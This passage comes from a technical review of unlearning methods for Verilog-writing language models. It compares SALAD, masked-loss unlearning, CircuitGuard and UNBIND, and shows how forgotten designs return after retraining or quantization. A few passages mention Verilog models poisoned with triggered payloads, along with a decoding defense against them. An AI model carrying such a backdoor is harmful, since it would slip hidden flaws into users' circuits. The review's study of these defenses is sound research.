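Liu and colleagues tested behaviour because BLEU, a text-overlap score from machine translation, did not separate correct from incorrect answers to the same problem. The scores overlapped too much to tell the two groups apart. FR is also a text-overlap score, so the same caution applies to it.

*RTLLM* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sets three goals for each answer: valid syntax, correct function and good design quality. *SALAD* reports syntax and function. The version of RTLLM with 50 designs covers arithmetic, memory, control and miscellaneous circuits, according to *VeriGRAG* (2025). Its designs average 48 lines, against 16 for VerilogEval.

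Both benchmarks use Pass@k, which *SALAD* lists for $k$ = 1, 5, 10 and 15. The entries look like percentages, but they must be numbers of problems solved. The column headings refer to 156 samples for VerilogEval and 50 for RTLLM. The percentage of 50 problems solved is always an even number, and the RTLLM columns include many odd numbers, such as 9, 25 and 39. The clean model's "83" on VerilogEval with 15 tries therefore means 83 out of 156, or 53%.

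Wang and colleagues used VerilogEval to test the models that had unlearned RTLLM, and RTLLM to test the models that had unlearned VerilogEval. This table gives the number of problems solved with functionally correct code after three passes of unlearning, with percentages added.

| Model | VerilogEval, 1 try | VerilogEval, 15 tries | RTLLM, 1 try | RTLLM, 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 38 (24%) | 83 (53%) | 9 (18%) | 18 (36%) |
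| Sensitive | 43 (28%) | 82 (53%) | 12 (24%) | 19 (38%) |
| GA | 0 | 1 (1%) | 0 | 0 |
| GD | 14 (9%) | 21 (13%) | 0 | 3 (6%) |
| PO | 23 (15%) | 63 (40%) | 0 | 0 |
| NPO | 33 (21%) | 57 (37%) | 0 | 2 (4%) |
| RMU | 35 (22%) | 75 (48%) | 11 (22%) | 17 (34%) |
| SimNPO | 32 (21%) | 67 (43%) | 7 (14%) | 18 (36%) |

After one pass of GA over the 50 RTLLM problems, the model solved 48 VerilogEval problems on the first try, the most of any model. After two passes it solved 3, and after three it solved none. Zhang and colleagues saw the same collapse on the invented authors. GD's retain term slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

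RMU and SimNPO kept most of the model's skill on both benchmarks. On VerilogEval with 15 tries, the model treated with RMU solved 75 problems, while the clean model solved 83.

### Why the clean model is the yardstick for skill

Unlearning has harmed a model's coding skill only if the model does worse than the clean model. The sensitive model is the wrong baseline because it learned some of its skill from the designs the firm is removing, so even a perfect removal would look like damage.

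Measuring RMU's loss against the clean model instead of the sensitive one can make it look larger or smaller. With five tries on VerilogEval, the RMU model solved 60 problems, 5 fewer than the sensitive model (65) and 14 fewer than the clean model (74). On the first try, it solved 35, which was 8 fewer than the sensitive model and 3 fewer than the clean one.

These comparisons also give a rough idea of the noise. The sensitive model in the VerilogEval columns was trained on 50 more examples than the clean one, out of some 27,000. That should hardly matter, yet the two differ by 9 problems with five tries. If separately trained models can differ by that much, the 8-problem gap between RMU and the clean model at 15 tries could be chance, and so could most of the smaller gaps in the table. The collapses of GA and GD are far too large to be chance.

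Wang and colleagues' table doesn't support their suggestion that unlearning can improve a model by removing harmful memorisation. They say NPO and RMU beat the sensitive model's first-try score on VerilogEval. NPO did so only after one pass, when it solved 46 problems against the sensitive model's 43, and it fell to 41 and then 33 with later passes. RMU never solved more than 39.

The clean 8B model in *SALAD* is not very skilled, solving 24% of the hand-written VerilogEval problems on the first try. The largest Llama 3.1 model solved 57.0% in *Revisiting VerilogEval* (2024), and by 2026 the best models reach nearly 88%, according to *RTL-BenchLS*. The same study gave eight models a harder task, describing a circuit in words and then rebuilding it from that description, and the best model succeeded about 23% of the time. A stronger model has more skill to lose, and much of that skill would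 involve long designs, which a benchmark of 16-line exercises doesn't test.

### The missing test for private IP

The coding results cover only the 36 of 90 models that unlearned a benchmark. The main text of *SALAD* gives no Pass@k for any model that had unlearned the private modules, so the effect on coding ability is unknown for the removal that matters most to a design house.

The benchmark results give some reason to worry that forgetting private designs would damage a model's general Verilog ability. NPO, the method the final comparison picks for private IP, did tolerably on VerilogEval after forgetting 50 problems, but it did very badly on RTLLM after forgetting 156. After a single pass, it could solve only 1 of RTLLM's 50 problems in 15 tries, compared with 18 for the clean model, and it produced valid syntax for only 10. A larger forget set means more updates per pass, and the private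 set has 703 modules, four and a half times as many as VerilogEval. However, forgetting VerilogEval may be unusually harmful, because its exercises are the basic circuits that larger designs use.

However, the NPO model's first pass may have been fairly harmless. After a pass over the private modules, the model still reproduced 36% of their text, about as much as the clean model, which it could hardly have done if it had lost its ability to write Verilog. The FR score doesn't measure whether the circuits work, though, and a Pass@k test on this model would have settled the question.

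FR also can't rule out that a model still outputs a working copy with renamed signals. The same group had already run formal equivalence checks for *VeriLeaky*, but the main text of *SALAD* reports no such check on the unlearned models. It also reports no relearning test, which would show whether a little more training brings the modules back.

Later summaries have claimed more than the data support. Knechtel and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on *SALAD*, write in their 2026 review that methods like SimNPO can "surgically scrub sensitive IP", along with benchmarks and backdoors, and preserve robust Verilog coding performance. For benchmarks this is roughly right. SimNPO came close to the clean model on FR and matched it on RTLLM with 15 tries, though it solved 67 VerilogEval problems to the clean model's 83. For backdoors, *SALAD* selects SimNPO in its final comparison but reports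 no count of triggered payloads and no coding test.

Wang and colleagues advise using SimNPO cautiously on in-house designs and choose NPO instead. SimNPO lowered FR on the private modules to 0.8%, while a model that had never seen them scores 37.85%. Removing a design that thoroughly also removes the ordinary Verilog around it. The claim that SimNPO removes private IP surgically cites this paper, but the paper contradicts it.

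## Methods built for hardware code

Most of the methods in *SALAD* try to make the model forget every word of a private module, including `module` and `endmodule`, which it needs for any circuit it writes. In late 2025, two groups published methods designed around the structure of Verilog. Liang and colleagues edit the model's weights but don't target Verilog's fixed grammar for forgetting. Mashnoor and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and damp some of the model's internal signals while it writes.

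### Leaving the grammar out of the loss

Liang and colleagues give each token $x_t$ of a forgotten design a mask value $m_t$. The value is 0 if the token is a reserved Verilog word, such as `assign` or `wire`, or if it lies between two special markers that they insert around text they want to protect. Otherwise it is 1. The loss on the design is the average over the unmasked tokens:

$$L=\frac{\sum_t m_t\,\bigl(-\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\bigr)}{\sum_t m_t}$$

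The model still reads the masked tokens, but no update aims to make them less likely.

The 4-bit counter from the start of the report has 47 words and symbols, and 14 of them are reserved words. With those blanked out, this is what the model has to forget:

```
______ counter4 (
  _____  ____       clk,
  _____  ____       rst_n,
  ______ ___  [3:0] count
);
  ______ @(_______ clk __ _______ rst_n)
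    __ (!rst_n) count <= 4'd0;
    ____        count <= count + 4'd1;
_________
```

Ten names, four numbers and 19 symbols remain. If a pair of markers also protected the line that opens the clocked block, which is nearly the same in every counter, the count would fall by two names and three symbols.

The mask is justified because unlearning can damage a model's syntax. In *SALAD*, one pass of NPO over a benchmark left a model that could write valid syntax for only 10 of 50 problems. Deciding how much to protect is harder. Liang and colleagues also count operators, punctuation and numbers as grammar, but their formula masks these only inside the markers, which they place using the IEEE standards for the language. If the markers covered all of these symbols and numbers, only the ten names in the counter would be left to forget. A model could then satisfy the loss by writing the same circuit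 with new signal names, which is still a working copy.

Even the reserved words reveal part of a private design, because the order of `always`, `reg` and `posedge` in a file reflects how many register stages the design has.

For software, *Scrub It Out!* (2025) uses a mask to apply gradient ascent only to short secrets, such as an email address or a password, and trains the model in the ordinary way on the surrounding code. The secret in a private multiplier, by contrast, is spread over the whole module. Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *UNBIND*, tried the method on whole Python functions, a task it was not designed for. The model's overlap with the forgotten code fell by only 20% on one collection and 2% on another.

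Leaving Verilog's grammar intact during unlearning may also make a forgotten design easier to recover. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the names of invented authors and then trained it a little more. Training on questions with the same wording about other authors brought the names back more readily than training on different questions about the same authors. Verilog modules share much more wording with one another than biographies do, though these experiments didn't include circuits.

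### The floor, and where it stops

The other half of the method turns the masked loss $L$ into a penalty for each design, and ignores any design whose penalty is already small:

$$\phi=\frac2\beta\log\bigl(1+e^{-\beta(L-\gamma)}\bigr),\qquad \text{batch loss}=\frac1{N_{\text{act}}}\sum_{i:\ \phi_i>L_{\min}}\phi_i$$

Here $N_{\text{act}}$ is the number of designs in the batch that are still above the floor $L_{\min}$. Liang and colleagues set $\beta=2.5$, $\gamma=0$ and $L_{\min}=0.35$. With $\gamma=0$ the penalty is the same as SimNPO's, so only the mask and the floor are new.

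The penalty is highest, at 0.55, when the model knows a design perfectly, and it falls as the loss rises. It reaches the floor when

$$1+e^{-2.5L}=e^{0.35\times2.5/2}=1.549,\qquad\text{so}\qquad L=-\frac{\ln 0.549}{2.5}=0.24.$$

A mean loss of 0.24 corresponds to an average probability of $e^{-0.24}$, or 79%, for each unmasked token.

| Average probability per unmasked token | Mean loss $L$ | Penalty $\phi$ | Strength of the push |
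|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| 78% | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0 |

The method behaves much like gradient ascent that switches off separately for each design. Liang and colleagues describe a push up to twice as strong for designs whose loss is below $\gamma$, but this never happens at their settings because a loss can't be below zero.

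They chose 0.35 because it was the model's loss on held-out code after one pass of fine-tuning, apparently to make a forgotten design about as surprising as code the model had never seen. But the formula compares the floor with $\phi$, and the held-out loss is on the scale of $L$. A loss of 0.35 means a probability of 70% per token, and the floor that would stop unlearning there is 0.28. The mask adds to the mismatch because an ordinary loss includes the easily predicted reserved words. If 30% of the tokens are reserved words that the model predicts perfectly, a loss of 0.35 over the whole text is 0.50 over the remaining tokens, or a probability of 61% per token. With the printed settings, unlearning therefore stops well before a design looks like unseen code.

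Returning a design's probability to the level of unseen code is still a better goal than driving it to zero, because it comes close to matching a clean model. But a clean model doesn't assign every design the same probability. It might give the tokens of a plain counter 90% on average, so a rule that stops at 79% would push the counter's probability too low. In *SALAD*, the clean model averaged 51% on the private modules, so the same rule would leave their probabilities far too high. The sensitive model averaged only 68%, so the typical private module would count as forgotten before unlearning began.

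A user can also recover a design when the model gives each correct token a probability of 79%. Random sampling would reproduce a 200-token module word for word less than once in $10^{20}$ attempts. But a token with a probability of 79% is always the model's first choice, so a user can get the whole module by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always take its first choice.

Real probabilities are uneven, which can be better or worse for the firm. The same average fits a model that gives 190 of the 200 tokens a probability of 99% and the other ten a probability of 1%. If those ten are signal names the designer chose, the model still retains the rest of the circuit. Training can also overshoot the floor, because updates meant for one design change weights the model uses for others. Liang and colleagues do not report the loss on the forgotten designs after unlearning or how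 much of the designs' text the model still reproduces.

### Results on four models

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned three open code models (CodeLlama 7B, DeepSeek-Coder 7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B) and one open general model (Llama 3 8B) for six epochs on 1,000 samples from the public RTLCoder data. They then removed 100, 200 or 300 of the samples from the models and compared their method with gradient ascent (GA) and SimNPO. The table gives Pass@1 on held-out RTLCoder tasks.

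| Model | Before unlearning | 10% forgotten | 20% forgotten | 30% forgotten | SimNPO, 20% forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 49% | 47% | 45% | 44% | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 50% | 49% | 24% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 55% | 55% | 57% | 53% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 57% | 56% | 53% | 55% | 20% |

The three code models lost almost no performance and usually needed a single pass. According to the paper's summary, GA and SimNPO needed four to seven passes, though its detailed results show only two or three for Llama 3 8B. The code models' VerilogEval scores dropped by two or three points after they forgot 30% of their data, which is at most five of the 156 problems and could be noise.

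Results were weaker for Llama 3 8B. After it unlearned 30% of its data, its Pass@1 fell from 53% to 24%, and from 70% to 34% on a set of simpler tasks. GA and SimNPO scored even lower, at 15% and 10% on the held-out tasks. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model not being designed for code. That would be a serious limit, since the main experiments on private chip designs all used Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of the same size. On VerilogEval, though, the same unlearned model's score fell only from 35% to 28%, and the paper doesn't explain why the drop was so much smaller on that test.

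The RTLCoder samples also differ from private chip designs. GPT-3.5 wrote the whole set, so the 700 to 900 samples the model was meant to keep probably resemble the ones it was meant to forget. A company's own multiplier would have fewer similar samples in the retain set. It is unclear whether that would make the multiplier easier or harder to forget, and results on RTLCoder samples aren't enough to determine this.

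Liang and colleagues trained no clean model, though this would have taken only another short fine-tuning run on 700 to 900 samples. Instead, they stopped each method when its Min-K%++ score came near 50%, on the grounds that models usually score about that on text they haven't trained on. In *SALAD*, however, the clean model's score ranged from 38% to 75% across the five forget sets. Liang and colleagues also use Min-K%++ to measure forgetting in their main comparison, so methods stopped near the target score are unlikely to fail.

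Stopping every method at the same score makes the comparison of coding skill fairer, but it may favour the mask. Min-K%++ is computed only from the least predictable tokens in a design, which are seldom reserved words. The mask limits forgetting to tokens that are not reserved words, so it could lower the score with a smaller change to the model as a whole.

The results on the other forgetting measure are weaker. Liang and colleagues call it PrivLeak, but define it as the probability that the model regenerates code from the forget set, which isn't the *MUSE* definition. Their method lowered it from 0.87–0.98 to 0.55–0.72. If that definition is taken literally, the unlearned models still regenerate forgotten code more than half the time, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of near-complete forgetting.

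The comparison with SimNPO is weaker than it looks, because the versions of GA and SimNPO that Liang and colleagues write down have no retain loss. On Python functions, Shan and colleagues ran SimNPO with a retain loss that penalises changes to the model's predictions on retained code. After unlearning, their Qwen model solved 79 of the 164 Python exercises in HumanEval+, compared with 78 before. Its overlap with the forgotten code was 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 1, very close to the clean model's 0.091.

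Liang and colleagues' method also runs without a retain set, which helps a firm that no longer has one. They did not test the mask and the floor separately, so the gap between their method and SimNPO shows the combined effect of the two, not how well either works alone.

### CircuitGuard: damping features as the model writes

Mashnoor and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,000 public modules, of which they marked some 300 as proprietary. They then looked for internal signals that were stronger for the marked modules, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as a longer list of numbers $z$, called features, and then rebuilds $h$ from them. Training it minimises

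$$\bigl\|h-g(f(h))\bigr\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1,\qquad z=f(h),$$

where $f$ is the part that produces the features and $g$ is the part that rebuilds the activations. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at or near zero for any given text. Each feature should then respond to something fairly specific, such as one kind of multiplexer.

They did this for layers 18 to 28. The percentages in the paper imply about 16,000 features per layer, compared with 4,096 activations. They fed the model 100 proprietary-marked modules from its training data and 100 others it had never seen, then averaged each feature over each group. They marked a feature as critical for memorisation if its two averages differed by more than a threshold.

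When the model later writes code, CircuitGuard multiplies each marked feature by $1-\alpha$, rebuilds the activations and passes them to the next layer. With a strength of $\alpha=0.6$, a feature value of 5 becomes 2.

The selection rule has two weaknesses. It selects features by the size of the difference and ignores its direction, so it also marks features that were stronger for the unseen modules, and damping those has no obvious connection with memorisation. The two groups may also differ in subject. Mashnoor and colleagues marked modules such as cryptographic cores and specialised accelerators as proprietary, and they don't say whether the unseen group had the same mix. If it didn't, a feature that responds to any cryptographic circuit would count as critical, and damping it would make the model worse at all such circuits. Cryptographic cores kept out of training would have made a better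 comparison group.

The paper also gives two different feature counts. Its layer-by-layer list adds up to 275, about 0.15% of all features, which matches the abstract. A later passage on adjusting the strength for each prompt refers to 1,552 features over the same eleven layers and doesn't explain the difference.

### What the steering costs

On the functional test, the base model got 24% of designs right, the fine-tuned model 42%, and the fine-tuned model with CircuitGuard 36%, so steering lost a third of the gain from fine-tuning. On a ten-point quality scale, the three scored 6.40, 7.37 and 6.75, a loss of nearly two thirds of the gain. Mashnoor and colleagues call this trade-off acceptable. They don't report the steering strength or the number of damped features used for these results, so the scores can't be matched to a figure for how much leakage that setting prevented.

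A separate set of results gives similarity and quality together. "Drop in similarity" refers to how much less the output resembles the original design.

| Type of circuit | Features damped | Strength $\alpha$ | Drop in similarity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinational logic | 60 | 0.9 | 10% | 7.7 |
| Combinational logic | 120 | 1.1 | 80% | 6.0 |
| Counters | 20 | 0.7 | 40% | 7.4 |
| Counters | 20 | 0.9 | 80% | 6.1 |
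| Routing | 180 | 1.1 | 80% | 6.1 |
| Routing | 20 | 1.3 | 80% | 7.5 |

According to the abstract, CircuitGuard reduces similarity by up to 80% while maintaining quality. In three of the four settings with an 80% drop, quality was 6.0 or 6.1, lower than the base model's average before any Verilog fine-tuning. Mashnoor and colleagues label those three settings as oversteering. Only the fourth setting, routing circuits with 20 damped features, kept a good score.

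That exception used a strength of 1.3, although the method defines strengths only from 0 to 1. A strength of 1 turns a feature off, and anything higher makes the multiplier negative, which pushes the activations in the opposite direction. An 80% drop may also be over-forgetting.

The data in the CircuitGuard paper do not support its claim that the method works across circuit types. Mashnoor and colleagues report that features found on combinational logic kept 85% of their effect on sequential circuits and 78% on arithmetic ones, with transfer rates of 12% to 15%. The table they cite covers a "complex" category and gives rates of 0.12% to 0.15%, a hundred times lower. Those rates match the number of transferred features divided by the total number of features in the eleven layers, which does not measure leakage. According to the table's caption, the suppression columns were all zero and the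 paper omits them.

The version that adjusts its strength to each prompt has a different flaw because it never checks whether an answer resembles a private design. It estimates how likely the prompt is to trigger memorised code and picks a starting strength. Then it generates an answer at that strength and at several higher ones, scores each for quality, and returns the highest-scoring one. It stops early if quality drops by more than a fifth from one answer to the next. Since quality generally falls as the strength rises, it will tend to return the answer with the least protection.

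CircuitGuard never changes the language model's weights, so anyone who can run the model without the extra networks recovers the fine-tuned model and everything it memorised. The method is therefore suppression, although it is presented as unlearning. It doesn't protect a company that distributes the weights.

### Work from 2026

No unlearning method from 2026 seems to be built specifically for hardware code. In a May 2026 review, Knechtel and colleagues name only *SALAD* as a remedy for leaked IP that avoids retraining. This is weak evidence, because the same discussion omits both of the 2025 methods above.

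*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) defends Verilog models against planted payloads by changing how a poisoned model picks its output, without unlearning. On three code models and two benchmarks, it cut the attack's average success rate from 89% to under 2% with no loss in code quality. The paper leaves for future work an attack that hides the trigger in the functional requirements, where a user would have to type it to describe the circuit.

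The recent work closest to unlearning private designs is on ordinary software. In *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) report that their method, PROD, makes models forget more effectively and keep more of their skill than earlier methods do on three tasks. PROD did less well in Shan and colleagues' experiments, where even its better result only about halved the overlap with the Python code to be forgotten.

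Shan and colleagues' own method, UNBIND, is a more careful relative of CircuitGuard. It works at one layer and uses two directions. The first, $w$, is the direction that best separates the activations for forgotten code from those for retained code, allowing for how widely each group varies. The second, $v$, comes from the gradients of the loss, and is chosen as a direction in which a small change should make the forgotten tokens less likely. For each token, UNBIND computes how far the activations $h$ lie beyond the average for retained code, and edits them only if that distance reaches a threshold $\tau$:

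$$a=\max(w^\top h-s,\,0),\qquad h'=\begin{cases}h-\kappa\,a\,v & \text{if } a\ge\tau\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the average of $w^\top h$ over retained code, and the strength $\kappa$ is 20. CircuitGuard instead damps the same features it uses for detection, and does so at every token, whatever the text. Shan and colleagues tested both choices. When they also used $w$ for the edit, more of the code the model was meant to forget remained in all four of their settings. When they edited every token, the model solved no problems on MBPP+, another set of Python exercises, in three of the four.

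They fine-tuned two code models on 8,280 functions to keep and 300 to forget, and also trained clean models without the 300. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on two collections of code, CodeSearchNet and The Stack:

| Measure | CodeSearchNet: sensitive | Clean | UNBIND | The Stack: sensitive | Clean | UNBIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with forgotten code (BLEU) | 0.485 | 0.091 | 0.004 | 0.153 | 0.087 | 0.004 |
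| Forgotten functions with an exact run of 50 tokens, of 300 | 201 | 11 | 0 | 188 | 50 | 1 |
| HumanEval+ problems solved, of 164 | 78 | 71 | 76 | 91 | 87 | 91 |
| MBPP+ problems solved, of 378 | 225 | 227 | 219 | 233 | 233 | 236 |

The 50-token test is much harder to pass than any test used on an unlearned model in the hardware studies. For each function, the testers tried six prompts five times each: the original, a reworded version, one with code formatting, and three that included the first 16, 32 or 64 tokens of the answer.

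UNBIND kept the model's skill but made it forget too much compared with the clean model. Its overlap with the forgotten code is about a twentieth of the clean model's. Shan and colleagues' combined score counts zero overlap as perfect, so it gives UNBIND 98.6 out of 100 on The Stack and the clean model 60.0, although the clean model never trained on the functions in question. Steering doesn't have to aim for zero overlap. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and Abitante (2026) used the invented authors to measure how close their steered model came to one that had never trained on the data. When they removed 1% of the authors, it came closer than any rival method.

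UNBIND's over-forgetting may do little damage, since it seems to stay close to the targets. Shan and colleagues searched the retained code for functions that do similar work to the forgotten ones, and the Qwen models' loss on these rose by at most 0.5%. The equivalent check for a chip company would be to test whether a model that has forgotten one multiplier can still write others. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Mashnoor and colleagues report such a test. A Verilog trial of UNBIND would also need formal equivalence checks, because both of UNBIND's leakage measures detect only matching text.

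## What comes back after more training or compression

All the tests described so far examine a model immediately after unlearning. A chip firm will usually go on to fine-tune the model on its next project's designs, and it may compress a copy to run on cheaper machines. Experiments on general language models since 2024 have found that either step can bring back text the model had stopped producing. In a relearning test, the owner fine-tunes a copy of the unlearned model a little further and measures how much of the forgotten content returns.

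### Same answers, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether training a model to match the outputs of one that never saw certain material also erases that material. They trained a small model of 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, with Korean as the material to forget, and a clean model on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the first model until its next-token probabilities almost exactly matched the clean model's in both languages, which is ideal unlearning judged by outputs. But when they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the fine-tuned model learned it much faster than the clean one.

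A third model started from random weights and was trained to match the clean model in the same way. It learned Korean about as fast as the clean model did, so the edited model's head start must have come from weights left over from its original training. The result was the same when a model had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The models were tiny and the skills were broad, so the size of the head start may not carry over to a Verilog model that has to forget a secret multiplier design.

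The small added change described earlier, which spoils the output but leaves the design in the model, is easy to undo. Suppose a late layer lowers the correct token's score by 9.2 relative to the others whenever the text looks private. The token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.01, but the earlier layers still compute the correct token. Further training that removes this reduction restores the whole module at once, along with every other module hidden the same way.

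*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar account, in which small changes near the output cut accuracy sharply but leave the internal representations nearly intact. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found direct evidence in small networks, where fine-tuning on unrelated data after a concept was erased moved the weights almost entirely back along the direction of the erasure.

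### Training on some of the forgotten material, testing on the rest

If a design comes back after the owner trains the model on that same design, the result proves little. Two studies from 2024 therefore trained on one part of the forgotten material and tested on another.

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, June 2024) used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten of the invented authors from *TOFU*. The researchers chose one book by each author, fine-tuned the model on questions that never mentioned it, and then asked for its title. After light unlearning, the model named the book more than 70% of the time. Heavier unlearning made recovery harder, and success also fell when the extra training went past 40 steps. In a second experiment, the researchers made a model unlearn an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel. Training it on general facts about the characters that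 included none of the excerpt brought back some of the exact wording, though the test had only 15 passages.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, published in October of that year, started from a definition of removal:

$$I\bigl(U(\theta);\,Y\bigr)=0$$

Here $Y$ is the answer to some question, $\theta$ are the weights before unlearning, $U(\theta)$ are the weights afterwards, and $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. For a private multiplier, $Y$ might be whether the designer used three pipeline stages or four. If somebody could study the unlearned weights and guess the number better than chance, the weights still contain information about the design. The definition only works for details that nobody could guess from public knowledge.

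To estimate this, they divided each collection of facts into five groups of 157. They made Llama 3 8B forget all five, retrained it on four of them (628 facts), and tested it on the fifth with multiple-choice questions. They limited the unlearning so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. Their measure was the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

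For facts the model had learned in pre-training, the rate was at least 88% for every method tested, including RMU and gradient difference (GD). Most of the information was hidden but still in the weights.

The fourth collection is closer to a chip firm's situation. It paired random names with random birth years, which the model learned by fine-tuning. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rates for GD and for training on wrong answers were below 35%. Each question had four choices, so even a model that knew nothing would have a recovery rate of at least 25%, and GD may have come close to removing the birth years.

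That is encouraging, because a firm's designs usually enter a model through fine-tuning too. In *SALAD*, however, GD erased the private modules far more than was needed to match a clean model's scores, and the GD models that had unlearned a benchmark lost most of their Verilog skill. Hu and colleagues also recovered facts about the invented authors, even though those facts had been added by fine-tuning.

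The difference is probably because the birthdays are unrelated, while an author's books often appear in the same answers. Hu and colleagues tested this idea on lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" sometimes occurred. They made the model forget the pair and then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". After 17 steps, the model produced the pair 100% of the time if it had originally occurred seven times, 23% if three times, and 0% if once. Modules from one chip project share signal names, bus interfaces and submodules, so they are probably more like the books than the birthdays.

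Hu and colleagues found that in models treated with RMU, multiple-choice answers came back easily but sentence completions did not. Writing out a module is more like completing a sentence than choosing from four options, so the 88% figure may overstate how much of a design would return.

Later work has mostly made the problem look worse. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) lists studies that recovered forgotten knowledge by fine-tuning only on the retain set (the data the model is meant to keep), and even with a single training step. Chip firms do this kind of fine-tuning anyway, so routine training could bring removed designs back.

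### Telling recovered memory from fresh learning

If an unlearned model writes a private multiplier after the firm trains it on other in-house designs, it may have retained the multiplier, or it may have learned the house style from the new designs and worked out the rest. The number of training steps can't show which happened unless the tester knows how many steps a model never trained on the multiplier would have needed.

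Deeb and Roger dealt with this by using facts that don't help to predict one another. As a check, they gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its accuracy never rose above 31.2%. In an early version of the experiment, however, a few names appeared more than once in the data with different birthdays, and the retraining brought the forgotten facts back. When they replaced the duplicates, most of the facts no longer returned after GD. A small overlap was enough to reverse the finding, and circuits overlap far more than birthdays do.

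With circuits, the tester therefore has to give the clean model the same extra training and count only what the unlearned model recovers beyond what the clean model learns. The experiment on Korean and English used this control, as did *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which measured how much extra training a model needed to match the knowledge of a model trained on all the data. A model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of the forgotten material, while a model whose training data had never contained that material needed 350 steps. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) applies the control to numerical models of fact databases, and counts recovery as leakage only when it exceeds that of a retrained model given the same update.

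Reporting recovery as the gain in accuracy can still mislead. If one method cuts accuracy to 10% and another to 30%, and both models reach 50% after more training, the first shows the larger gain although both models hold the same amount of the removed knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares methods at the same starting accuracy and reports the accuracy they reach on facts left out of the extra training.

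The amount of extra training also affects recovery. When Yoon and colleagues gave every model the same number of steps, checked it after each one and kept the highest score, data on the forgotten topic lost most of its advantage over other data. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as text about the books. An earlier benchmark had concluded that recovery depends on how closely the extra training data matches the forgotten topic, but Yoon and colleagues noticed that its data sets differed in size, so some models had received more updates than others.

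### When the model collapses but the content survives

In SALAD, models could not solve any Verilog problems after gradient ascent (GA). Xu and colleagues' results suggest that private designs could remain in a model even after it loses this skill. They sent 100 removal requests, one after another, to a model with 6 billion weights, using arXiv abstracts and GitHub code as the data. Then they fine-tuned it once on all the data covered by those requests. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

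| Method and learning rate | Forget set, after unlearning | Forget set, after relearning | Retain set, after unlearning | Retain set, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA, $3\times10^{-6}$ | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| GA, $5\times10^{-6}$ | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| GA, $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| NPO, $3\times10^{-5}$ | 37.8% | 57.0% | 37.9% | 45.6% |

In the first two rows, the model looked ruined, but a short round of training restored it completely. Reworded prompts, worked examples and compression all failed to revive models in this state, so tests that leave the weights unchanged would have missed the knowledge that remained. The damage became permanent only at a learning rate six to ten times higher, which also destroyed the model's other abilities.

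The table is weaker evidence about particular documents. Xu and colleagues used the same texts for relearning and testing, and they compare the result with the original model instead of one that never saw those texts. Accuracy on the retain set also recovered, so much of what returned was probably general ability.

The third row also shows that membership tests can mislead. GA lowered the AUC of Min-K% from 70.8% to 26.1%, and relearning raised it to 74.5%, although the model's accuracy stayed near 2%. Xu and colleagues explain that the probabilities of forgotten texts can recover faster than those of retained texts, which makes the two groups distinguishable again. A rebound in a membership score, like SimNPO's on the private modules in SALAD, is therefore weak evidence that the model is recovering a design.

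The distance a model's activations had moved from the original model's predicted which models would recover, before anybody retrained them. This distance was measured in each layer along the two directions in which the activations vary most, then averaged over layers. After GA at the two lower learning rates, the average was about 10 and 12, and at the highest it was 133. But a large distance here meant a broken model, so the measure can't be used to certify a clean removal.

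### Compressed copies

Compression avoids the question of fresh learning, because the model sees no new data. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest point on a grid. For $N$ bits, the spacing $\Delta$ and the stored value $Q(w)$ are

$$\Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},\qquad Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right).$$

Compressing a model by storing its weights in fewer bits can undo unlearning, because it rounds each weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the largest weight is 200, so the values are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.56 apart at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 40 to 42, both numbers round to 50 at 4 bits and the change is lost. At 8 bits they round to 40.6 and 42.2, and the change survives.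 Unlearning methods usually change weights only slightly to protect the model's other skills, so coarse rounding erases most of the changes.

The October 2024 experiments used the news articles and Harry Potter books from *MUSE*. This table gives the overlap between the models' continuations of the books and the real text.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
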